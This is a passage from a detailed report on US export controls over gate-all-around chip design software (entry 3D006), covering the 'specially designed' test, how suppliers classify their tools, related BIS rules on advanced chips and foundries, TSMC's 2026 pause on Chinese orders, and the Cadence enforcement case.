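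Reinsch and Junusova raise a more serious objection, that controls push Chinese customers towards Chinese suppliers. Each sale an American company loses can fund a rival's research, and it leaves the American company less to spend on its own. EDA companies spend more than 30 percent of their revenue on research and development. Synopsys's revenue in China, excluding Ansys, fell by 22 percent in its 2025 financial year, and its managers said that companies it could not sell to were turning to local suppliers. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 study of export controls by the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, similarly finds that Huawei recovered from American restrictions partly by developing its own technology.

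This evidence counts more against broad bans than against 3D006. Synopsys lost sales in China after several rounds of restrictions, but its losses to local companies were mainly at older nodes, where 3D006 does not apply. American suppliers' share in China had also been falling since around 2019, before the control existed. A narrow control lets American suppliers compete for most Chinese customers, which keeps from Chinese rivals most of the revenue that a wider ban would give them.

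The export controls still give Chinese software suppliers a protected market for gate-all-around tools, though it is small while few Chinese companies can get such chips made. *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (TechNode, 2026) reports that Huawei has since connected Chinese design programs into a working set. However, analysts quoted in *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?* (Cao, 2026) expect Chinese suppliers to have great difficulty breaking the American hold on the market.

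The industry has a financial interest in this argument. According to CSIS, the equipment makers Applied Materials and Onto Innovation and the EDA trade association funded the paper by Reinsch and Junusova. Even so, the paper's summary ranks shortages of skilled workers and weak enforcement as more pressing threats to the United States than Chinese replacement of American design tools. Wessner (2026) takes a middle position in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, arguing that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead without investment at home.

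### Agreement with other countries

Congress had already stated a preference for multilateral export controls, which it called the most effective kind in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. It also warned that one country's controls work less well when buyers can easily get the item elsewhere. In that case, the country loses the sale and the buyer still gets the product.

That danger was smaller for EDA than for chipmaking machines. After the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in October 2022, it needed Japan and the Netherlands to join because companies there make essential machines (Center for a New American Security, 2023). The three leading EDA suppliers were already under American law, so the Wassenaar agreement mattered mainly for smaller foreign suppliers.

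The agreement also let other governments act under their own laws. The alternative is for Washington to apply American law to foreign companies. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes how this happened under CoCom, the group through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. When Washington was dissatisfied with enforcement, it extended its own controls to companies in allied countries, which set off political crises with their governments.

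CoCom also shows a weakness of large groups, because as it grew, enforcement weakened and members had more reason to depart from its rules. CoCom had 17 members at its end, and Wassenaar has 42. Members can also apply the same text differently. STMicroelectronics, a European chipmaker, told BIS in 2022 that the EU had no standard definition of "specially designed", so each member state's agency interpreted the term itself.

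The control was narrow because Wassenaar's members had to agree to it by consensus. Some American politicians had wanted BIS to require a licence for every sale of EDA software to China. Wassenaar's members could not easily have agreed to that, because they control items without agreeing on a common list of target countries, and the arrangement's purpose is to limit the spread of weapons. Controlling software for a transistor with plausible military uses fitted that purpose, but stopping Chinese companies from designing commercial AI accelerators would have been much harder to justify to all 42 members.

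The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* notes growing interest in smaller groups of like-minded countries for this reason. A smaller group can exclude Russia and agree on wider controls, but it also excludes some countries whose companies might sell the restricted product.

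## What separates a gate-all-around design tool from other design tools?

Nanosheet chips go through the same design flow as FinFET chips, and engineers mostly use the same families of programs for both. The software differs mainly after synthesis, when it has to account for the physical shape of transistors and wires. These differences matter legally because 3D006 covers only software "specially designed" for gate-all-around chips, and a supplier can add nanosheet features to a program that its customers already use for FinFETs.

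### Choosing the channel width

Some illustrative dimensions, which do not describe any foundry's process, show how much finer a choice of widths nanosheets allow than whole fins do.

The current that a transistor can carry depends on its effective width, which is the distance around the part of the channel that faces the gate. On a fin 50 nm high and 6 nm wide, the gate covers both sides and the top:

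effective width of one fin = 2 × 50 + 6 = 106 nm

One, two or three fins give 106, 212 or 318 nm, with nothing in between. In a stack of three sheets, each 5 nm thick and W nm wide, the gate covers all four sides of every sheet:

effective width of the stack = 3 × 2 × (W + 5)

Sheets 20, 30 and 40 nm wide therefore give 150, 210 and 270 nm. A designer usually wants the smallest transistor that is fast enough, and the smaller steps often allow a closer fit:

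| Effective width needed | Smallest FinFET that is enough | Smallest nanosheet stack that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 100 nm | 106 nm | 150 nm |
| 140 nm | 212 nm | 150 nm |
| 200 nm | 212 nm | 210 nm |
| 250 nm | 318 nm | 270 nm |

If gate capacitance and leakage both rise in proportion to effective width, a circuit that needs 140 nm has 29 percent less of each with nanosheets than with fins. The saving in switching power is smaller because the wires have capacitance too. If the transistor gates account for half the total capacitance, switching power falls by about 15 percent. For a circuit that needs only 100 nm, a single fin is better unless the foundry also offers a narrower sheet, such as one 13 nm wide, which would give 108 nm. Synopsys also presents this finer choice of widths as a way to save power.

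The effect on speed is less simple. A transistor takes roughly this long to charge whatever it drives:

time ≈ capacitance × voltage ÷ current

Widening a transistor from 150 to 210 nm raises its current by 40 percent and cuts the time it needs to charge a fixed load by 29 percent. But it also raises the gate capacitance by 40 percent, so the preceding circuit takes longer to switch the transistor on, and the whole path can become slower.

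The software therefore has to choose the sizes along a path together. A path of 20 logic gates with three possible widths each has 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion, and with five widths it has about 95 trillion. No program tries them all, so a typical optimiser resizes transistors according to the slack on each path and then repeats the calculation.

Designers also choose among several threshold voltages, the voltages at which a transistor turns on. A transistor with a lower threshold switches faster but leaks more current. Academic researchers can now study both choices with GT2N, an open process design kit (PDK) for a 2 nm nanosheet process.

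FinFET tools have always picked among cells of different strengths, and TSMC's 3 nm FinFET process already lets designers mix cells with different numbers of fins in one block. Nanosheets add finer size steps to a problem that the software could already solve, so it is hard to distinguish a gate-all-around optimiser from an ordinary one.

### Models, unwanted capacitance and heat

To design with a new transistor, engineers need a model of it, which is a set of equations that predicts its current and capacitance at any voltage. The foundry measures test transistors, adjusts the model's parameters until the predictions match, and puts the result in the process design kit (PDK). A nanosheet model has to work across a range of sheet widths and account for quantum effects that shift the threshold voltage in very thin sheets.

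The simulator that solves the equations needs less change. BSIM-CMG, the standard industry model for FinFETs from the University of California, Berkeley, also covers gate-all-around transistors, and a setting selects the transistor's shape. Semiconductor Engineering's *Impact Of GAA Transistors At 3/2nm*, published before nanosheet production began, reported that the basic physics was the same but that the industry was still validating its models and design flows.

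Handling unwanted resistance and capacitance takes more new work. Every wire resists current, and any two pieces of metal close together store charge, so a finished layout contains thousands or millions of small, unintended resistors and capacitors. Parasitic extraction estimates their values from the layout and passes them to timing analysis.

The most accurate extraction method is a field solver, which divides the space around the metal into small pieces and calculates the electric field in each. It is too slow for a whole chip, so extraction programs solve many common arrangements in advance and look for matching ones in the layout. The arrangements for fins don't suit nanosheets, where gate metal fills the gaps between the sheets and faces the source and drain at several heights. Siemens' *Mastering parasitic extraction at the 3 nm process node* (2024) recommends tools with "advanced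 extraction capabilities" for such designs, though Siemens sells these tools.

Small errors in extraction add up along a path. An illustrative stage with a resistance of 1,000 ohms and a capacitance of 10 femtofarads has a delay of roughly the product of the two, or 10 picoseconds, so twenty such stages take 200 picoseconds. If the software underestimates the capacitance by 10 percent, the signal arrives about 20 picoseconds later than predicted, which is 6 percent of a clock cycle at 3 gigahertz. A designer who doesn't trust the extraction has to leave that much margin in each clock cycle, so the chip runs slower than it could.

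Heat also leaves a nanosheet transistor differently. A fin can pass heat straight down into the silicon, but insulator and gate material surround each nanosheet, and silicon dioxide conducts heat only about a hundredth as well as bulk silicon. So more of the heat has to leave through the source, the drain and the metal wires.

Heat shortens a wire's life by speeding up electromigration, in which the current gradually pushes metal atoms along the wire until it breaks. With a typical value for copper in the standard formula, warming a wire from 105 to 115 °C roughly halves its expected life. Synopsys told SemiWiki, a chip design website, that its custom design tools include self-heating in their electromigration checks and run those checks while the engineer is still drawing the wires. FinFETs heat themselves too, so this is another existing feature that nanosheets make more important.

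### Cell libraries and backside power

Nanosheet processes need new standard cells because the old layouts contain fins. The foundry or a library supplier draws each cell and simulates it at many combinations of load, voltage and temperature to produce the timing tables that the design software reads. A library with 500 kinds of cell, for example, would grow to 6,000 versions with three sheet widths and four threshold voltages, and simulating each version at nine corners would take 54,000 rounds.

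Library suppliers and EDA companies have to work on these cells together. If a cell is very small, for example, the router may not have enough room to connect a wire to each pin. Synopsys' *From Gate All Around to Complementary FETs* describes adjustments at several levels, from gate length and wire spacing to pin access and the layout of whole blocks. An EDA company therefore tunes its placement and routing programs for a particular foundry's process, and much of the special support for nanosheets comes from this tuning.

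Some nanosheet nodes also move the power wires to the back of the chip. In older designs, power and signal wires share the layers above the transistors. Moving the power wires leaves more room for signal wires and shortens the route from the supply to each transistor. Intel introduced backside power together with nanosheets in its 18A process, whereas TSMC's first nanosheet process keeps the power wires on the front.

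The software then has to plan wiring on both sides, place the connections that carry power up to the transistors, and recalculate how heat spreads through much thinner silicon. The clock wiring can also move to the back. *Design Space Exploration of Backside Clock Meshes for 2 nm GAAFET BSPDN* (2026) examines this for clock meshes, which distribute the clock signal through a grid of wires. It cites papers from 2025 and 2026 on building clock trees across both sides, so researchers are still working out how to automate the task.

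Backside power does not depend on the shape of the transistor. Intel tested it in 2023 on a chip with FinFETs. A program that supports backside power but has no features specific to nanosheets would therefore have only a weak link to the transistor that 3D006 names.

### Steps that barely change

Engineers write the same RTL for a nanosheet accelerator as for a FinFET one. They also use the same methods to find logical mistakes in simulation, confirm that the netlist does the same thing as the RTL, and add the circuits that let a factory test each finished chip.

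Synthesis changes a little because it uses delays from the new library and has more sizes to choose from. Routing in the upper metal layers, far above the transistors, also changes little. A company without nanosheet tools can therefore complete and test the logical design of a nanosheet chip, and reuse that work if it later has to switch to a FinFET process.

### The "specially designed" test

The Bureau of Industry and Security's test for "specially designed" took effect in October 2013 as part of a reform of the rules on military equipment, and most of its examples are physical parts. The test has two stages, called "catch" and "release". An item that meets a catch condition is specially designed unless one of six releases applies.

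Paragraph (a)(1) covers an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the performance or functions in the control entry. BIS gives the example of a garage door opener, which sends an electrical signal as a controlled detonator does and could be used to set off explosives. The opener is not specially designed for that purpose, because its short range and simple coding are not what makes a detonator work well. By the same reasoning, a program that compares two netlists is useful in nanosheet design but not peculiarly responsible for it, while a module that optimises sheet widths is much closer to the controlled function.

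Paragraph (a)(2) is broader because it covers software "for use in or with" any commodity described on the Commerce Control List, which includes most chips.

Two of the releases matter most for design tools. Paragraph (b)(3) releases software that has the same function, performance, form and fit as software used with an ordinary product already in production. A product counts as ordinary here if it is not on the list, or is on it only for anti-terrorism reasons. BIS treats chips under 3A991, an entry that covers many commercial processors, as ordinary. For software, "form" means its design, logic flow and algorithms, and "fit" means its ability to connect with another item.

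Suppose a supplier has sold a routing program for years to designers of ordinary FinFET chips, and a customer now wants to use the same version for nanosheets. Paragraph (b)(3) should release it, because it is identical to software already in use with ordinary chips. Changing only the part that reads the PDK's files is probably a change of fit, which the release permits.

A new routing algorithm for nanosheets would alter the program's form. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) makes a similar distinction with an aircraft fuel pump. A manufacturer can reshape a civil pump to fit a military aircraft and keep the release, but loses it by using stronger materials so that the pump works at higher pressure.

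Whether the new algorithm needs a licence could still depend on how the supplier sells it. If FinFET customers receive it in the next ordinary update, the updated program is in use with ordinary chips, and the supplier can argue that (b)(3) releases it. That argument is much weaker if only nanosheet customers receive the algorithm, as a separate product.

Paragraph (b)(4) releases software that a company developed knowing it would be used with both controlled and ordinary items. The company needs documents from the time of development to prove this, such as design papers, marketing plans or contracts. According to BIS's FAQs, it doesn't matter which use came first or which brings in most of the sales. A program that a supplier planned from the start for both FinFETs and nanosheets could qualify even if nearly all its buyers design nanosheet chips.

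Read literally, (b)(3) might release even a tool that works only for nanosheets, because a nanosheet phone processor can be an ordinary product under this test and such processors are already in production. BIS would be unlikely to accept that reading, since it would leave 3D006 with almost nothing to control.

The releases also arguably do not fit design tools at all. Engineers use EDA software to create a chip, and the software never connects to the finished product, so it is doubtful that they use it "in or with" the chip. But paragraph (a)(2) contains the same phrase, so if the phrase excludes design tools, that paragraph does not catch them either. The question is then whether the program is peculiarly responsible for gate-all-around design.

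In February 2021, ten months before Wassenaar members agreed on the entry, the Semiconductor Industry Association argued in its *Request for BIS to Publish a Request for Comments* (2021) that the definition worked very well for parts and components but poorly for software. It said the releases did not match the way companies create and distribute programs, and it singled out EDA software, which it described as "completely agnostic to the final product" in most cases. The association represents chip companies that want fewer licence requirements, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made much the same technical point in its 2022 rule, writing that design programs differ from one another in their capabilities, not in the type of chip.

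### The 2022 comments

BIS published the control without listing the features that would make a program specially designed for gate-all-around chips. It asked the industry to suggest some, and mentioned wiring, synthesis, placement, clock trees, heat, power and signal quality as possible areas. Its examples included a highly efficient automatic router and a simulator that lets an engineer change a circuit and quickly see the effect. Those features would also be useful for FinFET chips, so the examples do little on their own to distinguish gate-all-around tools.

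The companies wanted BIS to explain the legal test first. Export Compliance Daily summarised their comments in September 2022:

| Who commented | What they asked BIS to clarify |
|---|---|
| Synopsys | That (b)(3) and (b)(4) can release EDA software from 3D006 |
| Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens together | How the test applies to software that is common to gate-all-around and other chips, and to software that is not |
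| STMicroelectronics | That certain EDA software is not specially designed for gate-all-around chips, and may not meet the entry's other conditions either |
| A working group of semiconductor companies | That the releases can apply even to some software designed for gate-all-around chips |

In their joint comment, the three leading suppliers called their question "binary and threshold". They said an answer would make their own classifications more accurate and help them decide when to ask BIS for a formal ruling. The working group also proposed different wording for the entry and its technical notes. It wrote that customers could need licences "when and if" someone identified specially designed software. So a month before the control took effect, the group was not treating any particular product as covered.

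Either answer would have caused problems for BIS. If it confirmed that the control did not cover shared tools, suppliers would have a reason to merge their nanosheet features into ordinary products. If it said that nanosheet features brought a whole program under 3D006, the control could extend to tools that Chinese companies were using for FinFET chips, well beyond the narrow entry that Wassenaar members had approved.

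BIS does not appear to have answered this question publicly. It last updated its FAQs on the test in December 2016, long before it introduced the control. As of August 2026, the definition still had notes on gaskets and garage door openers but no example about EDA software. The ESD Alliance briefing in June 2026 described 3D006 as covering "certain" specially designed software and cited no clarification.

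A supplier that is unsure about a product can request a ruling on it. If the Commerce, Defense and State Departments all agree that a program shouldn't be treated as "specially designed", BIS can classify it under an entry that doesn't use the term. BIS may have settled some cases this way, but private rulings give other suppliers no guidance. Without a ruling, each company classifies its own products and bears the risk of being wrong.

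### How suppliers classify their tools

Siemens' public *Export Control Classification of Software products* has 35 entries for electronic design. Only two, Calibre GAA and Aprisa GAA, fall under 3D006. The ordinary versions of both fall under the lightly controlled 3D991. Aprisa does placement and routing, and Calibre is a family of programs that check a layout and extract its resistance and capacitance.

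| Step | Siemens product | Usual classification | Separate gate-all-around version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating the RTL | Questa | 3D991 | None on the list |
| Synthesis | Oasys-RTL | 3D991 | None on the list |
| Reducing power at the RTL stage | PowerPro | 3D991 | None on the list |
| Placement and routing | Aprisa | 3D991 | Aprisa GAA, 3D006 |
| Layout checks and extraction | Calibre | 3D991 | Calibre GAA, 3D006 |
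| Analysing the power supply | mPower | 3D991 | None on the list |
| Adding test circuits | Tessent | 3D991 | None on the list |

The controlled versions are for the design steps where the transistor's shape matters most, while the logical steps stay under 3D991. PowerPro optimises power, a function named in 3D006, but Siemens keeps it under 3D991, presumably because it has no special connection to gate-all-around transistors.

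Calibre GAA is a less obvious case, since layout checks alone probably fall outside 3D006. Extraction is closer to the controlled functions because it supplies the figures engineers need to improve timing. Siemens does not give its reasoning and may have preferred caution. Classifying a product too strictly adds paperwork and perhaps loses some sales, whereas an illegal export can bring heavy penalties.

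Siemens also says it lists part of a product separately when that part has a stricter control than the rest, so the two GAA products are probably add-ons to the ordinary programs. For another Calibre product, which falls under a different entry, Siemens gives the number of an official BIS ruling. It gives none for the GAA products, which suggests that it classified them itself. Both GAA products have the matching EU code, 3D006.

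Selling the nanosheet features separately lets Siemens keep supplying ordinary Calibre to FinFET designers without a licence under 3D006. Siemens probably also has to leave the controlled code out of the ordinary download. If it sent everyone the full program with the nanosheet features locked, it might be exporting controlled software to every customer, even those without the key.

Synopsys and Cadence do not appear to publish comparable lists. When the Bureau of Industry and Security brought a case against Cadence over sales to a Chinese military university, it classified the company's design software under 3D991 or outside the control list. But those exports took place between 2015 and 2020, before 3D006 existed, so the case doesn't show how Cadence classifies its nanosheet features now.

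Synopsys and Cadence describe nanosheet support in their announcements as an extension of existing products. Synopsys (2020) introduced a certified set of tools and instructions for analogue and mixed-signal circuits on Samsung's 3 nm gate-all-around process, built on its general Custom Design Platform. Eight months later, Synopsys (2021) announced that it had added power optimisation for gate-all-around transistors to its Fusion Design Platform, which it also sold for other kinds of chip. By then, Synopsys and Samsung had sent the design of a complex nanosheet chip to production. Synopsys' *Life Beyond 3nm* (2021) describes it as the first gate-all-around system on a chip. Clarke reports in *Cadence has tools for Samsung gate-all-around process* that Cadence completed a Samsung test chip based on a standard processor design, and names Innovus, Cadence's general program for digital layout.

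These announcements don't settle the legal question. Synopsys and Cadence may since have split off the nanosheet features, as Siemens did, or they may treat the programs as shared tools that (b)(3) or (b)(4) releases. Outsiders can't tell which, so they can't add up the market shares of controlled products from public information.

### Working without the controlled version

A customer with only the ordinary Siemens programs can still design a FinFET chip from start to finish. For a nanosheet chip, the customer can write the RTL, simulate it, produce a netlist and plan the tests, but will have difficulty from the layout stage onward.

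Ordinary placement software might produce a rough layout of a gate-all-around chip. It treats each standard cell as a rectangle with pins and a table of delays, whatever transistors are inside, and the library can list different sheet widths as different cells. If the software could read a nanosheet library, it could place the cells in rows and connect many of them. But it would lack the supplier's tuning for that process, so it might place cells in combinations that the foundry forbids or miss chances to save power. The customer would need more rounds of repair to the layout and would end up with a larger, slower or hotter chip.

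The final checks are a harder obstacle, because foundries require approved software for them. Without Calibre GAA or an approved rival, the customer cannot show that its layout is ready to manufacture, so the foundry would not accept it. The customer also cannot rely on its timing results, because they depend on accurate extraction.

The customer could look for another supplier, but a rival program might fall under the same entry. It could also hire a design-service company, such as Taiwan's Alchip or Global Unichip, which would prepare the layout from the customer's netlist. The customer would then not receive the controlled software.

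## What other rules govern chip design work for China?

A Chinese company that doesn't use controlled nanosheet tools still faces several other American rules. Most of them depend on how powerful the chip is, where it will be made or who the customer is, so they apply to FinFET chips as well as nanosheet ones.

### Limits on finished chips

In October 2022 BIS added an entry for high-performance chips, 3A090, to the Commerce Control List and required a licence to send them to China. The first version covered chips that were fast at arithmetic and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling versions with slower connections in China. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection speed and set limits on arithmetic alone, using a score called total processing performance (TPP):

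TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × bit length of the numbers

A chip that performs 150 trillion of these operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, just enough for the strictest tier, 3A090.a. A chip that scores at least 1,600 also belongs in that tier if its score divided by its area in square millimetres is 5.92 or more.

The area-based test works against a designer who moves to a denser process. An accelerator with a score of 2,000 and an area of 400 square millimetres has a performance density of 5.0, which leaves it in a lower tier. If a newer process lets the designer fit the same circuits into 300 square millimetres, the density rises to 6.7 and the chip enters the strictest tier, even though its score is still 2,000.

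These limits also cover chips made outside the United States. Many foreign manufacturers of such chips rely on American software, technology or tools, and in October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security used that reliance to extend its authority to their products, according to its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). TSMC may therefore need an American licence to send a Chinese company chips that the company designed.

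The 2022 rules also require a Chinese company that uses American EDA software to design a chip above the limits to get a licence before sending the production files to a foreign foundry, even if it used ordinary FinFET tools. In 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement for finished chips to more countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. A Chinese designer therefore cannot avoid the requirement by taking delivery in Singapore.

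### Know-how for gate-all-around chips

On September 6, 2024, BIS added another control related to gate-all-around transistors, entry 3E905. It covers the "technology" needed to develop or produce chips with these transistors, including process recipes (the settings a factory uses at each manufacturing step). In export law, "technology" means information, such as drawings, specifications and technical advice.

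A Chinese designer may need both software and know-how from abroad, under separate licences. Even if BIS approved the sale of a 3D006 tool to a civil company, an American engineer might still need a licence to teach that company how to lay out nanosheet circuits. BIS applies a presumption of denial to China under 3E905, the control on gate-all-around technology.

Entry 3E905 could also limit remote design work, because sending a finished layout from an American server to China is an export even if using the server is not. Whether the entry covers an ordinary layout is debatable, because it covers only information peculiarly responsible for the gate-all-around features. A file that mostly arranges a foundry's ready-made cells might contain little such information.

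Countries including Japan and Canada introduced similar controls on gate-all-around technology in 2024, under their own laws and outside Wassenaar. BIS requires a licence for 3E905 to every destination but offers an exception for countries with equivalent controls, which gives other countries a reason to adopt them. The exemption for 3D006 does not depend on equivalent controls.

### Any design software for an advanced chip made in China

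The broadest standing rule on EDA software took effect on December 2, 2024. A supplier needs a licence for any EDA software under US jurisdiction if it knows the customer will use the software to design an "advanced-node" chip for production in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo.

A logic chip is "advanced-node" if it has non-planar transistors or is made at 16/14 nm or below, so all FinFET and nanosheet processors qualify. The definition also includes some memory chips. In the same rule, BIS rewrote the part on DRAM (ordinary working memory) to cover the stacked, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used in AI accelerators.

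The rule applies regardless of how the design tool is classified. For example, Siemens can normally sell its Questa simulator to a Chinese company without a licence, but needs one if it knows the customer is designing a 7 nm chip for SMIC, China's leading foundry. The rule also covers technology computer-aided design (TCAD) software, which simulates the physics of transistors and manufacturing steps. This includes the nanosheet simulators that 3D006 leaves out.

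The customer's nationality does not matter either. If a German carmaker wanted SMIC to produce a 14 nm chip, its software supplier would face the same problem.

Under the regulations, "knowledge" includes having reason to know. During layout, a supplier can often tell where the customer plans to manufacture, because the tools need the chosen foundry's PDK and the customer may ask for help with it. The supplier may have no such sign while the customer is still writing and simulating its RTL, because the customer may not have chosen a foundry and the same RTL could go to TSMC or SMIC.

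A company that bought software to design chips for TSMC may need a licence for it if it later uses the software on a chip for SMIC. The switch could count as an in-country transfer, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines as "a change in end use or end user" within the same foreign country. BIS illustrates the definition with factory equipment, so its application to installed software is less certain.

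BIS generally presumes denial of licence applications under this rule, which overrides its milder policy on 3D006 for civil buyers. The milder policy therefore mainly helps Chinese designers who will have their nanosheet chips made by a foreign foundry.

BIS described the paragraph on EDA software as a clarification of an existing restriction, which suggests it thought the older rules on Chinese chip factories already covered at least some of these sales. Cautious suppliers may have refused such sales before December 2024, so a fall in sales after that date would not measure the rule's whole effect. For several weeks in 2025, BIS used letters to suppliers to restrict most EDA sales to China, whatever type of chip the software was for.

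### Software keys and two neighbouring entries

The December 2024 rule confirmed that software keys fall under the same controls as the programs they unlock. It also covers keys that only renew an existing licence. BIS mentioned keys for EDA tools, which it called important to developing and producing advanced-node chips.

Combined with the rule on advanced-node chips, this also affects users of ordinary tools. Suppose a Chinese company uses an ordinary layout program whose key expires in March, and its supplier learns in February that the company is designing a FinFET chip for SMIC. The supplier now needs a licence to send the next key, even though the company already has the whole program. A customer with a permanent key would not face this particular problem.

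BIS assumes that the user receives no licence key when it says that remote use of a tool is not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. A supplier that runs the tool on its own server but sends the customer a key may therefore be unable to rely on BIS's view.

Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) reports eight new entries in the December rule. Two, 3D992 and 3D993, concern software but do little to restrict ordinary circuit design. 3D992 covers software for developing or producing some of the most tightly controlled chipmaking machines. 3D993 covers software for another group of machines and some design software for multipatterning, in which a factory prints one dense layer in several passes.

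Multipatterning matters in China because SMIC cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns in one pass. It instead prints each dense layer in several passes on older machines, and software has to divide the layer among several masks. Both entries also help determine when US law covers machines made abroad. For example, a foreign company that uses 3D992 software to produce certain etching or deposition machines may need a US licence to send them to China. These rules would affect a Chinese chip designer mainly by limiting what its foundry can manufacture.

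### What foundries must presume

Before 2025, a foundry had to decide whether a design exceeded the American limits, and much of its information came from the customer. The weakness of this arrangement became clear in 2024, when investigators found that Huawei's AI accelerators contained chips TSMC had made for another company.

Since January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has required foundries to presume that any logic chip at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a 3A090.a chip for data centres. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the presumption also applies to companies that package finished chips, and they must meet all the requirements for 3A090.a unless they can rebut it.

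Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) lists three ways to do so. A designer that the US government has approved or authorised can attest that the chip is below the performance limit. A foundry can package the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, and verify the number of transistors. An approved packaging company can do the same check.

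The transistor limit is normally 30 billion. The foundry can estimate the number without trusting the customer's description, because it knows the density of its own process and the size of the chip:

estimated transistors = transistors per square millimetre × area

At an illustrative density of 90 million transistors per square millimetre, the limit of 30 billion transistors corresponds to about 333 square millimetres of silicon. Nvidia's A100 accelerator, with 54 billion transistors, would be far above the limit, while most phone processors would fall below it. Transistor count is a crude measure of AI performance, but it is much harder to misstate than a chip's purpose.

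According to a report in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*), smaller designers without approved status relied mainly on the transistor checks. BIS had approved 24 packaging companies worldwide for this purpose, six of them Korean.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took these checks away from many designers on the day it was published. The rule follows an executive order in using the term "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence", but its foundry provisions also cover ordinary logic chips.

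A foundry can no longer use either transistor check if the designer is in China, Russia or another country in a group that BIS treats as a concern. The same now applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule considers where the designer's ultimate parent company is headquartered as well as where the designer is located. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the restriction by ordering through a subsidiary in Japan.

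According to 이, the rule is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and dividing designs so that each chip stays below the transistor limit. But it also affects companies with no such plan. A Chinese designer of a small 12 nm television chip can no longer rely on the chip's low transistor count. Unless BIS approves or authorises the designer, the foundry must treat the chip as a data-centre accelerator and obtain a licence or find an exception.

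The rest of the rule limits the renting of AI hardware and has less bearing on design software. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that will give Chinese companies remote access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power, roughly that of 760 Nvidia H100s. Most EDA programs run on ordinary processors, so a Chinese engineer using one remotely would rarely come near the threshold. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and could still revise it.

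### TSMC's pause

The change affected orders immediately. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report published the day after the rule took effect, cites two people familiar with the matter as saying that TSMC had ordered a halt to affected Chinese work at 16 nm and below unless the customers obtained American licences. The Financial Times had reported a day earlier that TSMC and Samsung had suspended some shipments.

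TSMC's guidance generally limits these customers to its 28 nm and 40 nm processes, and to chips without HBM or advanced packaging, the technique that joins a processor closely to its memory. Staff must also check each customer's parent company, major shareholders, packaging suppliers and shipping routes more carefully. TSMC told Reuters that it would comply with the new rules as applicable and would not comment on market rumours.

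Another source told Reuters that some Chinese designers of AI chips were still using TSMC's 7 nm process until November 19. Reuters could not verify the arrangements, so it is unclear how many accelerators the pause affects or whether their designers had complied with the earlier rules. The US list of approved designers includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek, but The Straits Times reports that the list has no companies from mainland China.

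The pause may affect much more than AI chips. Morales (2026) writes in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that it threatens chips for phones, televisions and cars. Many of these chips use 16 nm or 14 nm processes that are about a decade old.

A customer that loses access to TSMC could try SMIC, which has its own FinFET processes, but the December 2024 rule on EDA software would then apply. The software supplier needs no licence to provide an ordinary FinFET tool to a customer designing a chip for production in Taiwan, unless it learns that the chip will be made in Shanghai instead. The November rule adds no restrictions on EDA software, but it could sharply increase the number of Chinese designers affected by the December 2024 rule.

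### Listed companies and their affiliates

The rules on chips and foundries matter less to a company already on the US Entity List. Besides Huawei, BIS listed the accelerator designers Cambricon in 2022 and Biren and Moore Threads in 2023. Suppliers need a licence to sell these companies any EDA software under US jurisdiction, including tools for planar chips. 3D006 therefore added little to the existing restrictions on several of China's best-known AI accelerator designers.

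Listed companies can try to buy through others. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters to investigate a new customer if it shares senior managers or technical leaders with a listed company, or if it asks for a product that was adapted for a company now on the list.

The restrictions do not currently apply to a subsidiary just because a listed company owns it. On September 30, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule that would have applied them to any company at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended the rule that November for a year. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to January 10, 2027. If the rule returns, EDA suppliers will have to check who owns their Chinese customers, and some customers that can now buy ordinary tools without a licence will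 need one.

### A report of new controls in September 2026

*US Extends AI Export Controls to Chip Design Software* (Hart, 2026), an article on the website Auton AI News, describes a "quiet expansion" of American export controls to design tools, announced in the week of September 17. It does not identify a rule, an agency document or an effective date, or specify which tools or customers the change would affect.

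The claim therefore remains unconfirmed. Hart's general description of design tools as under tighter scrutiny would fit the December 2024 rule equally well. A new control on a whole class of software would normally appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but the 2025 letters show that BIS can also act by privately instructing companies.

### The Cadence case

The clearest example of enforcement against an EDA supplier is the Cadence case, which concerned a listed customer. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls and to pay more than $140 million in penalties and forfeiture. The settlement covered a Justice Department criminal case and a BIS civil case.

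The customer was China's National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the armed forces. The United States had put it on the Entity List in February 2015 for using American components to build supercomputers that officials believed supported nuclear weapons work. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary continued to supply the university under the alias Central South CAD Center.

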